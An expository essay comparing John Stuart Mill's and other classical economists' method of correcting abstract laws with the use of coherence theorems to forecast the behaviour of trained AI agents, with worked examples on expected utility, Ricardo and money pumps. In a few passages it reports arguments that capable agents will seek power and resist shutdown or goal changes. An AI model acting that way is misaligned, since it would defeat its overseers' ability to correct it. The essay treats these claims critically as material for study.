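# Coherence theorems, trained AI agents and the classical economists' method of making allowances

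## Coherence, trained agents and the classical economists

Coherence theorems are mathematical results about choice. They start from a few conditions that a sensible agent's preferences might meet, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some conclude that an agent meeting the conditions chooses as if it were maximising a single numerical score, its expected utility. Others conclude that an agent breaking them exposes itself to avoidable losses. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have used these results to predict how very capable systems will behave. Early versions of such systems now exist as language models that browse the web, write and run code and work through long tasks. Their behaviour comes from training. Nobody wrote the theorems' conditions into them, and meeting the conditions exactly would take more computing power than any real machine has.

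Economists faced a gap of this kind two centuries ago. They deduced laws of wages, rent and profit from an imaginary person who cared about little except wealth. They knew that real people were different, and proposed correcting the laws for whatever the deduction had left out. John Stuart Mill called these corrections "allowances". Here, an allowance is a correction to a deduced conclusion for a cause that the deduction ignored. Ideally it specifies the cause, the direction and size of its effect, and the circumstances in which it applies. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between this method and the use of coherence theorems in AI. Each has its own literature, but the steps that apply the economists' method to AI systems are inferences.

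### Preferences, lotteries, expected utility and policies

A woman who can cycle to work or catch the bus likes a dry ride best, the bus next and a wet ride least. These rankings are her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003) gives the two conditions that economists generally impose on preferences. Hers are complete if, for any two options, she ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers a dry ride to the bus and the bus to a wet ride, she also prefers a dry ride to a wet one. Completeness is a stronger condition than it seems, because being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If she has no idea how to compare the bus with a lift from a tiresome colleague, her preferences are incomplete.

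A preference is also different from a choice. Someone who prefers cycling may take the bus because she wrongly believes that it is about to rain, or because her bicycle has a flat tyre. Economists have tried to define preference purely by choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts those attempts as failures. Anyone inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour therefore has to assume something about its beliefs.

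At eight in the morning she can choose to cycle, but she can't choose whether the ride will be dry. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, cycling gives her a 70 percent chance of a dry ride and a 30 percent chance of a wet one. Decision theorists call such a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. Assuming the bus always runs, taking it is a lottery with a single outcome.

To decide whether to cycle when the chance of rain is 30 percent, she needs a measure of how much worse the bus is than a dry ride, which her ranking of the three outcomes does not give her. A utility function provides this by assigning a number to each outcome, say 10 for the dry ride, 6 for the bus and 0 for the wet ride. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability. Cycling at 30 percent has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher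 than the bus's 6. At 40 percent the two options are equal, and at 50 percent cycling falls to 5, so the bus is better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent maximises expected utility by valuing the outcomes, estimating how likely each one is under each available action, and always taking the action with the highest average.

The numbers have no meaning outside this use, and multiplying them all by three and adding five would leave her choices unchanged. She doesn't have to do any arithmetic, either. If she always cycles below 40 percent and always takes the bus above it, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility, whatever goes on in her head. Coherence theorems concern this "as if" description.

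Her rule for the mornings is a policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. "Cycle if the forecast is under 40 percent, otherwise take the bus" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". A policy also covers situations that never arise, so two people can behave identically all year and still have different policies for a hurricane.

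### How a language-model agent is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run the network over a huge body of mostly human writing and adjust the numbers so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Levine describes this as reducing average surprise, where the surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of one in two has a surprise of about 0.7, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. Lowering the average brings the model's distribution over texts closer to that of human writing.

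This first stage does not require the model to have a consistent set of aims. The writing comes from millions of people who wanted different things, and a good predictor has to continue a keen cyclist's diary and a bicycle hater's letter to the newspaper equally well.

Levine lists the training that follows as training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, then "character training" to shape the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward and utility are both numbers, but Levine warns that treating the reward as the trained model's utility function is often wrong, especially when the model works in conditions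 unlike those of its training.

Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program reads the text the model produces, carries out any command in it (such as a web search or a piece of code), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In the terms of the last section, the text so far is the history and the next stretch of output is the action. "Trained agent" will mean an AI system that acts towards goals and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from explicit rules written by a programmer.

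Such an agent can answer the same question differently on different occasions, for two separate reasons. Suppose someone describes the commuter's tastes, gives a 35 percent chance of rain and asks a model to pick. The model outputs a probability distribution, perhaps 0.6 on "bicycle" and 0.4 on "bus". Software then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Over ten runs, "bicycle" will come up about six times. In a long task the early draws matter a good deal, because a different first step changes the text on which every later distribution depends.

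Operators can turn this randomness down until the software always takes the most probable token. That removes most of the variation between runs of one prompt, but the wording and context of the prompt still matter, because the probabilities depend on all of the preceding text. If the question puts the bus first, or follows an unrelated conversation about road accidents, the probability of "bicycle" may fall from 0.6 to 0.45. With the randomness off, the answer then changes from always "bicycle" to always "bus", although nothing about the weather or the commuter has changed.

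So a language-model agent certainly has a random policy, but it is harder to say whether it has preferences. A 60–40 split might come from a mild preference for the bicycle plus noise, from indifference, or from a mixture of the many people whose writing went into the model. We cannot tell which from one answer to one wording.

### The classical economists and their problem

O'Brien (2004), in *The Classical Economists Revisited*, places the heyday of classical economics between 1800 and 1850. The school began with David Hume and Adam Smith in the middle of the eighteenth century and ended around 1870. Four of its members matter here. David Ricardo (1772–1823) was its pure theorist. Nassau Senior (1790–1864), John Stuart Mill (1806–73) and J. E. Cairnes (1823–75) wrote at length about how an economist ought to reason. Senior was also the architect of the New Poor Law of 1834, Mill was the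 leading British intellectual of his day, and Cairnes was among the last true representatives of the school.

As O'Brien describes it, Ricardo made a few extremely restrictive assumptions and reasoned closely from them to a conclusion, often with only a token look at the world. The politician Henry Brougham suggested in the House of Commons that Ricardo must have "descended from some other planet". *James Mill on Method* quotes a contemporary, J. L. Mallet, who distrusted Ricardo's "entire disregard of experience and practice". The economist Joseph Schumpeter later called the habit of drawing startling policy advice from such bare models "the Ricardian Vice". O'Brien objects to drawing such advice from the models, but not to building them.

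The theory predicted that when wages rise above subsistence, population grows and farming spreads to worse land. This lowers profits and raises rents until growth stops, with workers back at subsistence and only the landlords rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the data consistently contradicted these trends, yet economists kept the theory for more than half a century, and its defenders blamed "disturbing causes" for the failed predictions. A disturbing cause is a circumstance of the particular case that the abstract theory leaves out but that changes the result, such as friction in mechanics.

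Some of those explanations may have been right, but it was hard to tell which. A country's wages depend on its laws, customs, inventions and harvests all at once, and an economist could not vary one of these while holding the rest fixed. Mill points out in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* that experiments are seldom possible in such subjects. When a forecast failed, economists therefore could not tell from the figures alone whether the theory was false or whether it was sound and something else had interfered.

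Senior and Mill each published an account of the proper method in 1836. In *Political Economy*, Senior held that the science rests on "a very few general propositions" which nearly everyone accepts on hearing them. The economist states the natural state of things as the general rule, then accounts for the anomalies that disturbing causes produce. Senior also denied that such conclusions entitled an economist to offer "a single syllable of advice", since an adviser has to weigh all the causes of human welfare and the theorist has looked at only one. Mill's version, with its allowances for disturbing causes, became the standard one. Cairnes lectured on the subject in Dublin two decades later, when economists disagreed about fundamentals. In *The Character and Logical Method of Political Economy*, he disclaimed any new method and said that he wanted to recover the standards of Smith, Malthus,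 Ricardo and Mill. The approach still has defenders. In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, Hausman argues that economists rightly draw their confidence mainly from their axioms, and that a mistaken prediction usually calls for a new model and rarely for new axioms.

### How coherence became a forecast about AI

Economists and game theorists had long assumed that agents maximise expected utility, and the coherence theorems were one of their reasons. Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped turn this into an argument about machines. The argument is roughly that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off with nothing in return. A sufficiently advanced system would avoid such trades, so it will look like a maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems* describes what writers usually infer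 next, which is that such agents will probably seek power and resources, and that they will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the reason for concern, which is that systems very good at pursuing goals are a serious risk if their goals differ from ours. It also discusses an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah that maximising expected utility, taken alone, rules out no behaviour. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that theorems of the kind claimed exist.

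When Omohundro was writing, there were no general-purpose AI agents to observe, so reasoning from an idealised one was close to the only option. Ricardo could at least observe wages and rents. Researchers today have one advantage over Mill, because they can put the same choice to a language model ten thousand times and change one word between runs. Nobody could experiment on the Corn Laws that way. But many of the forecasts concern systems more capable than any that exist, which researchers can't yet observe or test.

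The commuter example shows how the method can go wrong. The theory predicts that she takes the bus whenever the chance of rain passes 40 percent. One morning the forecast gives 55 percent and she cycles. Perhaps she had promised to ride with a friend. If someone had said beforehand that she will cycle with a friend she has promised to join unless the chance of rain is above about 60 percent, her ride confirms both the theory and the correction. If someone mentions the promise only after seeing her cycle, the explanation may still be true, but a similar one could be given for anything she does. An AI researcher who finds a model choosing inconsistently can likewise blame the wording of the prompt, the model's training or a shortage of computation.

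Which allowances must we make before the prediction drawn from coherence theorems describes a trained agent? Can anyone state the direction and size of each allowance before seeing what the agent does?

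## How the classical economists corrected abstract laws for real cases

In his 1836 essay, Mill compared the economists' imaginary wealth-seeker to Euclid's line, which Euclid defined as having length but no breadth, and which nobody can draw. Both are safe to reason from as long as nobody forgets that they are false. Mill regretted that economists, unlike Euclid, did not print their definition at the front of the book, where readers would be less likely to forget it.

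### Mill's procedure

The person in Mill's theory wants wealth and can judge which means will get it. Mill adds two other motives, a dislike of work and a wish to enjoy expensive things now, because these hold back the pursuit of wealth everywhere and all the time. Other motives interfere only sometimes, so he leaves them out at this stage. He applies the theory only to the parts of life where wealth is the main and acknowledged aim. He thinks that treating wealth as the only aim there comes nearer to the truth than any equally simple assumption.

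An economist's confidence in this picture comes mostly from introspection. Mill trusted the deductions so much in good part because he thought we can observe human desires, largely in ourselves, and correct for the ways other people differ from us. A researcher who assumes that a trained agent wants some outcome can't rely on introspection, because she can learn very little about a neural network from knowing what it is like to want a higher wage.

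Mill gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Weavers earn 15 shillings a week in one town and 12 in the next, for the same work. People who care only about wealth, ease and present pleasure will leave for the better-paid town. As they go, employers in the town they leave have to pay more to keep the rest, and employers in the other town can pay less, until wages are equal. Mill would call the conclusion that wages will become equal true in the abstract, because it rests only on causes common to every case of the kind.

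The economist then looks at the two actual towns for causes that the theory omits. Under the English poor laws a labourer could claim relief in the parish where he had a legal settlement, and moving away could put that claim at risk. Some weavers also dislike leaving the place they grew up in. Say the claim to relief is worth a shilling a week to a typical weaver, and staying at home is worth another shilling. People will then stop moving when the gap has narrowed to two shillings, and that corrected figure is the one to compare with the wage books. (Subtracting one shilling and then another presupposes that the two effects add up, which is not always true.)

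Mill claims that whatever is true in the abstract "is always true in the concrete with proper allowances". He limits what these allowances can explain away by requiring that the assumptions be correct as far as they go, and differ from the truth only as a part differs from the whole. A theory based on weavers' desire for higher wages meets this condition if they also want to stay near their families, because it has one of their motives right and the correction supplies the other. If weavers did not care about wages at all, no correction would help, since there would be no effect of wage-seeking to correct.

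### Tendencies and exceptions

Mill argues that a rising balloon is no exception to the law of falling bodies, because the law is that heavy bodies tend to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, but the surrounding air overcomes it. When an economist's general claim fails, Mill thinks the economist has usually asserted a result when the theory supported only a tendency, "a power acting with a certain intensity in that direction".

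A cause that explains a failed prediction should also have been at work in many of the successful ones, which makes allowances harder to abuse. The air that holds up a balloon, for example, also slows falling stones and apples. If attachment to home kept one town's weavers from moving, it should also have delayed the weavers of other towns who did move. Likewise, if an AI researcher blames the order of the options for one inconsistent answer, that order should also have shifted the probabilities in other runs, including those that came out as predicted, and she can check whether it did.

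Mill accepted talk of exceptions only for practical rules. Someone deciding whether to act must either act or not, so a slight change in the balance of reasons can reverse the decision. Similarly, a small disturbing cause may make no visible difference to a hundred choices in which an agent strongly prefers one option, and then reverse the next choice, in which it values two options almost equally.

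### Causes inside and outside the theory

The lost claim to relief and the attachment to home both keep weavers where they are, but Mill would put them in different classes. Losing relief affects weavers through their desire for wealth. The theory left it out only because it was too local, and an economist can include it by treating the claim as part of the pay for staying. Mill describes this as adding a "supplementary theorem" to the science. Attachment to home works through a different law of human nature and belongs to a different science. Mill says that an economist who has studied only economics will fail when applying his conclusions to a case where such a cause matters.

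The two classes differ in how much an economist can work out beforehand. An economist can use the parish rules and the rates of relief to estimate, at least roughly, what a weaver loses by moving. But a theory of wealth-seeking doesn't show how strong homesickness is, so the economist has to find that out by observation.

Cairnes drew the boundary less firmly. He would include land laws, custom and even religious scruples among the premises of economics, as far as they affect the pursuit of wealth and once economists can gauge their influence well enough. He compared the steam engine to a newly discovered planet, whose pull makes the others deviate from the paths that astronomers had calculated. His scheme allows economists more premises than Mill's does, but they still have to work out how strong an influence such as custom is.

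Corrections for trained agents seem to divide in a similar way, although this is an inference, not a claim either economist made. Decision theory can account for an agent that stops looking for a better option because searching takes time and money, since the agent may still be maximising expected utility once these are counted. But it does not predict that an agent will favour whichever option comes first in the prompt, or how strongly, because the agent presumably picked up that habit in training.

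Corrections can also improve with time. Engineers once guessed how much to subtract for friction from the results they got from mechanics, and later found laws of friction that let them calculate the amount. Mill expected similar progress in economics, until economists could estimate disturbing causes as accurately as the main effects. Economists had already included a few corrections in their treatises because they were so important. Mill's example was population growth.

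Cairnes was less hopeful about measurement. He observed that physicists do not regard a law as fully discovered until they can state exactly how strongly it operates, and economists could not do this. He opposed W. S. Jevons, who wanted to make economics mathematical, because nobody had shown that mental feelings can be expressed in precise quantities. Cairnes looks right about the economics of their time, since Mill's essay gives no measured size for any disturbing cause.

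### Checking the answer

After making the correction, the economist compares the forecast with what happened. Mill does not think that anyone can discover economic laws by collecting facts without experiments, but he wants the facts to check forecasts. A gap between forecast and result is often the only thing that would have drawn attention to a cause the economist had missed. Sometimes it reveals a more serious mistake, that the original assumptions left out what mattered most to the result.

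Mill also warns that concentrating hard on some causes draws attention away from the rest, so the more accurate the deduction, the less its author suspects an error. "The coherence, and neat concatenation of our philosophical systems", he writes, tends to pass for evidence that they are true. Rechecking the reasoning offers little protection, because an omitted cause does not appear in any of the steps. The same is true of a coherence theorem. A reader can check every line of a flawless proof without learning whether training produces agents that meet the theorem's conditions.

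Even after these corrections, Mill tells the economist to make "a large allowance" for causes that nobody has foreseen. This is sensible advice, but the allowance has no direction or size, so it widens the margin of error around a forecast and cannot move the forecast up or down.

Cairnes gave the facts much less authority. He held that an economic law describes a tendency, so statistics about wages or prices can neither establish nor refute it. A critic has to show either that the assumed motives and physical conditions do not exist or that the conclusion does not follow from them. He compared such a law to gravity acting on a weight that friction holds in place on a slope. Gravity still pulls on the weight, which will start to slide if the friction decreases. Similarly, he expected the prices of goods traded between countries to move closer to their costs of production as barriers between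 the countries fell.

That last claim is a good example of an allowance somebody could check, because it specifies a cause and the direction things will move when that cause weakens. But under Cairnes's rule, a failed prediction would not count against the law, and one could always suppose some further friction. His rule is reasonable when the premises have strong support of their own. For example, anyone can confirm from ordinary life that most people would rather have more money for the same work. When the premises are in doubt, disregarding failed predictions removes the best chance of finding out that they are false.

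### Ricardo's 6 or 7 per cent

Ricardo put a number on an allowance before looking at the facts, which economists did not often do, in the first chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). His general rule is that goods exchange in proportion to the labour needed to produce them. The rule does not account for some trades using much more machinery than others.

In his example, a farmer pays 100 men £50 each for a year's work, or £5,000 in total. With profits at 10 per cent, the corn sells for £5,500. A clothier also employs 100 men, but they work with a machine that another 100 men built the year before. The machine is worth £5,500, and the clothier needs the same 10 per cent on the money tied up in it. His cloth therefore has to sell for £550 more than the corn, or £6,050.

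When wages rise and profits fall from 10 per cent to 9, the corn still sells for £5,500. The clothier adds only £495 for profit on his machine, so the cloth sells for £5,995. The cloth is now about 1 per cent cheaper in terms of corn, although both goods take as much labour to produce as before. Ricardo judges that profits could probably never fall permanently by more than 6 or 7 percentage points, so the relative prices of these goods could not change by more than 6 or 7 per cent. At 3 per cent profit, for example, the cloth would sell for £5,665, which is 6.4 per cent less than at 10 per cent profit.

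He compares this with the effect of changes in the labour required, which his rule does include. If 80 men could grow the corn instead of 100, its price would fall by 20 per cent. Such improvements happen daily, while profits change only over years. Ricardo concludes that it would be wrong to ignore wages altogether and equally wrong to attach much importance to them. For the rest of the book he treats all the great changes in relative value as the result of changes in the labour required.

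This is close to a model allowance. It gives the cause, the direction (goods made with more machinery get relatively cheaper when wages rise), a maximum size and the circumstances in which it operates, and Ricardo worked it out without needing price records. But the maximum holds only for the goods in the example. If the clothier's machine were worth ten times as much, £55,000, his cloth would sell for £11,000 at 10 per cent profit and £7,150 at 3 per cent, a fall of 35 per cent. Ricardo himself says that the effect grows with the amount of fixed capital. He worked out a small correction for a moderately mechanised trade and then called the effect slight in general.

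### Cairnes's non-competing groups

Cairnes held that if workers everywhere could and did move to whatever work paid best, wages would become equal in proportion to the sacrifices the work demanded. He knew that real workers moved far less freely. A French labourer would rather stay in France than cross the Atlantic for double the pay. Within one country, poverty and ignorance kept large classes of people from competing for the better-paid jobs, and opinions about which trades were respectable had a similar effect.

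In his lectures on method, Cairnes treated these as disturbing causes that interfere with a general law. In *Some Leading Principles of Political Economy* (1874), he went further and divided workers into groups that do not compete with one another. The encyclopedia entry *Cairnes, John Elliott* calls this perhaps the book's most lasting contribution. If masons earned more than carpenters, a carpenter's son might become a mason, and enough such sons would bring the two wages into line. But a farm labourer's son in Victorian England would not become a barrister however much barristers earned, so competition did not bring those two wages into line.

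According to Chest of Books' *John Elliott Cairnes Continued*, goods exchange according to their costs of production within a group, where competition is free. Between groups, they exchange as goods do between countries, according to how much each side wants of what the other produces. If barristers' services are scarce and farmers badly want them, a barrister's day in court may exchange for many days of ploughing, and ploughmen won't move into the law in large enough numbers to bring the price down.

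Ricardo's correction took 6 or 7 per cent off the answer, whereas this one limits the old law to the cases where it holds and applies another law to the rest. To use it, an economist has to know who competes with whom, and he cannot learn that from the theory of wealth-seeking. Here too he might be tempted to declare two trades separate groups just because their wages stay different, in which case he would never see the law fail. He could avoid this by defining the groups from separate evidence, such as records of which trades the sons of carpenters and labourers entered, before looking at the wages.

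### The end of the wages fund

Until the late 1860s most British economists taught that at any moment employers had a fixed sum to spend on wages, called the wages fund. The average wage was this fund divided by the number of workers. With a fund of £1 million and 20,000 workers, the average would be £50. On this theory, a trade union that won £60 for its members must be taking the extra money from other workers, so unions could not raise wages generally.

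Francis Longe, an early critic of the wages-fund doctrine, denied that any definite fund existed apart from a country's general wealth, according to *Wages and Capital*, Frank Taussig's history of the doctrine. Longe did not change Mill's mind, but a book by Mill's friend William Thornton did. Mill responded in 1869 with *Thornton on Labour and Its Claims*, published in the Fortnightly Review. There he argues that one of Thornton's criticisms destroys part of the accepted theory, while the others call for additions to it.

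Thornton's fish auction requires only an addition to the law of supply and demand. On the beach at Hastings, fishermen sell their catch by starting at a high price and lowering it until somebody accepts. One buyer might take a lot at 20 shillings. In an ordinary auction, the same buyer might get it for 18 if nobody else would pay even that much. Supply equals demand at both prices, which Thornton thought refuted the law. Mill answered that the law holds at both prices but is incomplete, so economists need a second law to determine which price in the range people will pay. Thornton had more or less supplied this second law: the side that names the price has an advantage. In the labour market, the employer usually names the price.

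In the case of the wages fund, Mill questions the premise that a fixed sum goes to wages, instead of looking for a supplement to the law. If the fund were fixed, employers would spend the same total on wages however cheap labour became. But an employer hires people to make goods he can sell, and a fall in wages gives him no particular reason to expect more sales. A defender might reply that the money the employer saves pays wages in some other business. But Mill finds that an employer pays his workers and his household bills out of the same means, so the more he spends on one, the less he has for the other.

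In an invented example, an employer has £2,000 for the year after keeping up his buildings and machines. He pays 30 workers £50 each and spends the remaining £500 on his family. If the workers hold out for £55, the wage bill rises from £1,500 to £1,650, and the family has £350 to live on. The family is worse off, but no economic law prevents this. According to the Fortnightly Review article, the real upper limit is the wage that would ruin him or make him give up the business.

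Mill concluded that the doctrine that unions cannot raise wages had lost its scientific basis and "must be thrown aside". He kept the theory's claim that more people competing for jobs will lower wages, other things being equal.

No allowance could have saved the wages-fund doctrine, because an allowance corrects for something that disturbs a real effect, and the supposed cause here, a fund of fixed size, did not exist. One could let the fund grow a little when workers bargain hard, but then dividing it by the number of workers would no longer give the wage, and finding the wage was the fund's whole use. Cairnes still tried to rehabilitate the fund in 1874, according to *Cairnes, John Elliott*.

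Two details of the episode are awkward for Mill's method. He had warned in 1836 that the basis of an argument might turn out to be insufficient, yet he then taught the wages fund in his own treatise for two decades. And when he did reject it, he used no wage statistics. Thornton had pushed him into asking how an employer pays his bills, which he could have asked at any time. Cairnes recognised this sort of refutation, which attacks the premise itself.

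### Cliffe Leslie and the Ricardian vice

T. E. Cliffe Leslie, an Irish economist who wanted economics to be based on history, objected to starting from "the desire for wealth." In essays of the 1870s he argued that the phrase covers many different desires with different effects. One man saves for years to buy land, while another buys brandy. An economist who knows only that both want wealth can infer almost nothing about what a country will produce or how much it will save. Leslie also did not believe that people in a large and changing economy know enough about other trades to move to the best-paid one.

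The best reply is to separate the conclusions that depend on why people want wealth from those that do not. The man who wants land and the man who wants brandy will both take 15 shillings for a week's work over 12, because the extra money buys either, so the deduction about weavers still holds. The objection does defeat a deduction about saving, as Mill had partly conceded by denying that economics has any laws of consumption. The ignorance Leslie pointed to is an ordinary disturbing cause, though possibly a very large one. In coherence arguments, a utility function is as empty as "wealth" until somebody says what the agent values, so it is worth checking whether each prediction depends on those values.

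In his *History of Economic Analysis* (1954), Schumpeter used the term "Ricardian vice" for a fault in how Ricardo applied his deductions. He thought Ricardo had held so many things constant by assumption that his conclusions followed almost by definition, which left them unfit to guide policy. Senior had made a similar complaint a century earlier in *Four Introductory Lectures on Political Economy* (1852), in a passage that Cairnes reprints. Senior wrote that Ricardo was entitled to assume whatever he liked if he remembered that he had assumed it, but that he sometimes forgot. For instance, Ricardo stated as a plain fact that a tax on wages falls on the capitalist and not on the labourer.

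Senior also explains why such a mistake can last. Someone who reasons from observed facts to a startling conclusion goes back to look for the error, but someone who reasons from a hypothesis expects odd results and takes no warning from them. Forecasts that capable AI systems will resist being shut down are also startling. Whether to treat that as a warning of error depends on how closely the premises describe real systems.

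Cairnes answered that Senior's objections apply only to invented premises, and that economists start from real ones. Their conclusions are hypothetical because the premises are incomplete. Air resistance keeps a cannonball from following a perfect parabola, but the laws of motion behind the parabola are true. This is a fair defence of the claim that people prefer more money to less, but a weaker one of Ricardo's assumption that wages naturally settle at the level needed to buy what habit has made necessary for a labourer's family. Senior thought that assumption was usually false in civilised countries.

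The strongest defence of Ricardo against Schumpeter is Ricardo's own first chapter, where he identified what his rule omitted, worked out the direction of the effect and set an upper limit on its size. The Ricardian vice consists of skipping that work when applying the conclusion to policy, and Mill's procedure requires economists to do it. Alfred Marshall argued similarly in his preface to Bagehot's *The Postulates of English Political Economy* (1885), where he blamed the discredit of Ricardian reasoning on people who had misapplied it. This defence does not cover the wages fund doctrine, which economists used to tell trade unions that they could not raise wages. The error there was in a premise that the most careful writer on the method had himself accepted.

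## What the coherence theorems prove and what they assume

A forecast drawn from a coherence theorem, like the wages-fund doctrine, can fail because of its premises. Some of these premises are conditions of the theorem, and the forecaster adds others.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known of these results, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries. L ≽ M means that an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M means that it likes L strictly more. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which *There are no coherence theorems* gives in roughly this form:

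- Completeness: for every L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The commuter with the bicycle satisfies continuity if she will cycle when rain is unlikely enough and take the bus when it is likely enough. Someone who prefers cycling to the bus but would accept no risk of death for it, however small, breaks the axiom. For independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether the commuter has to go to work. If she prefers the bus to the bicycle this morning, she should also prefer "heads I stay at home, tails I take the bus" to "heads I stay at home, tails I cycle", since she stays at home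 on heads either way. Many people break this axiom in the Allais choices, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, even though it sounds hard to dispute.

An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if somebody can assign a number u(x) to each outcome x such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

U(L) = Σ p(x)u(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that L leads to x, and Σ tells us to add up the products for all the outcomes.

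We can work out the numbers from the commuter's choices. Her best outcome, the dry ride, gets a 10, and her worst, the wet ride, gets a 0. To find a number for the bus, we offer her a choice between the bus and a gamble on the two kinds of ride, and vary the odds. Completeness means she can compare the two at any odds, and continuity means that at some odds she is indifferent between them. She is indifferent when the chance of a dry ride is 60 percent, so the bus gets a 6. If a lift from the tiresome colleague is as good to her as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of a dry ride, the lift gets a 3.

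If we now offer her a coin toss between the bus and the lift, independence lets us replace each with the gamble on a dry or a wet ride that she finds equally good. The result is a single gamble with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45 percent chance of the dry ride. We can reduce any lottery over these outcomes in the same way, and she prefers whichever has the higher chance of the dry ride. Ten times that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The averaging comes from the way chances combine when one gamble leads to another.

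As Levine states the theorem, u is unique up to replacing it by au + b, where a is positive. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why u cannot vary more freely than that. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. She likes being dry with free hands best, being dry with an umbrella next, and being wet least. If these are worth 10, 5 and 0, the umbrella gives her 5 and leaving it at home gives 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If they are worth 8, 4 and 2, the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. The order of the outcomes has not changed, but carrying an umbrella has moved from halfway up the scale to a third of the way up. The theorem fixes these proportions but leaves open the size of the units and the position of zero, which also differ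 between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Savage and Wald

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, the agent already knows the probabilities, but real agents mostly have to form their own. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. For example, if the commuter can choose between getting £10 if it rains and getting £10 if the train is late, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. If her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits all of them, along with a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point.

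To get this, Savage had to assume that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that total bliss for everyone would then have to be available even if a meteor had wiped out the human race. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that Savage's theorem covers preferences in every conceivable comparison, whereas a researcher testing an AI system has only a finite list of its answers. He proposes using other theorems that deal with finite lists.

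In Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a policy is dominated if some other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero, of the possible circumstances. Suppose that on the commuter's scale the bus is worth 6 in any weather, and cycling is worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry. She could also cycle in a heavy waterproof, worth 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in the dry. Neither the bus nor the plain bicycle dominates the waterproof, but tossing a coin to choose between those two gives her an average of 3 in rain and 8 in the dry, which beats the waterproof in both. So the waterproof does not have the highest expected utility at any probability of rain.

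This theorem comes closer than the other two to the popular claim that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is wasting something. But it takes the scores for each kind of weather as given. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs them.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

People use stories about trades to show how incoherent preferences can lead to losses. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an essay critical of the whole approach, uses a version of an example from Omohundro. An agent prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and will pay $50 for each move. If it starts in San Francisco with $150, three taxi rides later it is back in San Francisco with nothing. It could have stayed put and kept the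 money, so it has followed a dominated strategy. No utility function can represent its preferences either, because San Francisco would need a higher utility than itself.

The loss depends on how much the agent will pay. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, makes two more swaps for free, and ends up with mushroom again. This shows as well as the taxi rides do that something is wrong with his preferences, but losing a penny is little reason to expect him to change them unless the trades are repeated.

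A Dutch book does the same for beliefs. In an example from the same essay, someone thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails, so he values a ticket that pays £1 on heads at 60p and one that pays £1 on tails at 70p. He buys both for £1.30 and collects £1 whichever way the coin lands. If his two probabilities had added up to 90 percent, a bettor could have bought both tickets from him for 90p and collected £1.

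Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which Andrews states as an equivalence, is that an agent's stated probabilities fit the ordinary rules of probability if and only if nobody can construct a set of bets that is certain to cost the agent money. Andrews proposes grading AI systems by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee against them for each unit of total stake. In the coin example, that profit is 15p in the pound, because the man pays 30p and 35p for two tickets that each pay 50p if they win, and only one of them will win.

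But the theorem covers only beliefs, so the traveller could have coherent probabilities for everything and still travel in circles. The theorem also assumes that the agent will buy or sell any ticket at the price its stated probability implies, so an agent that says 70 percent and then declines to bet loses nothing.

### Theorems, exploitation and rationality

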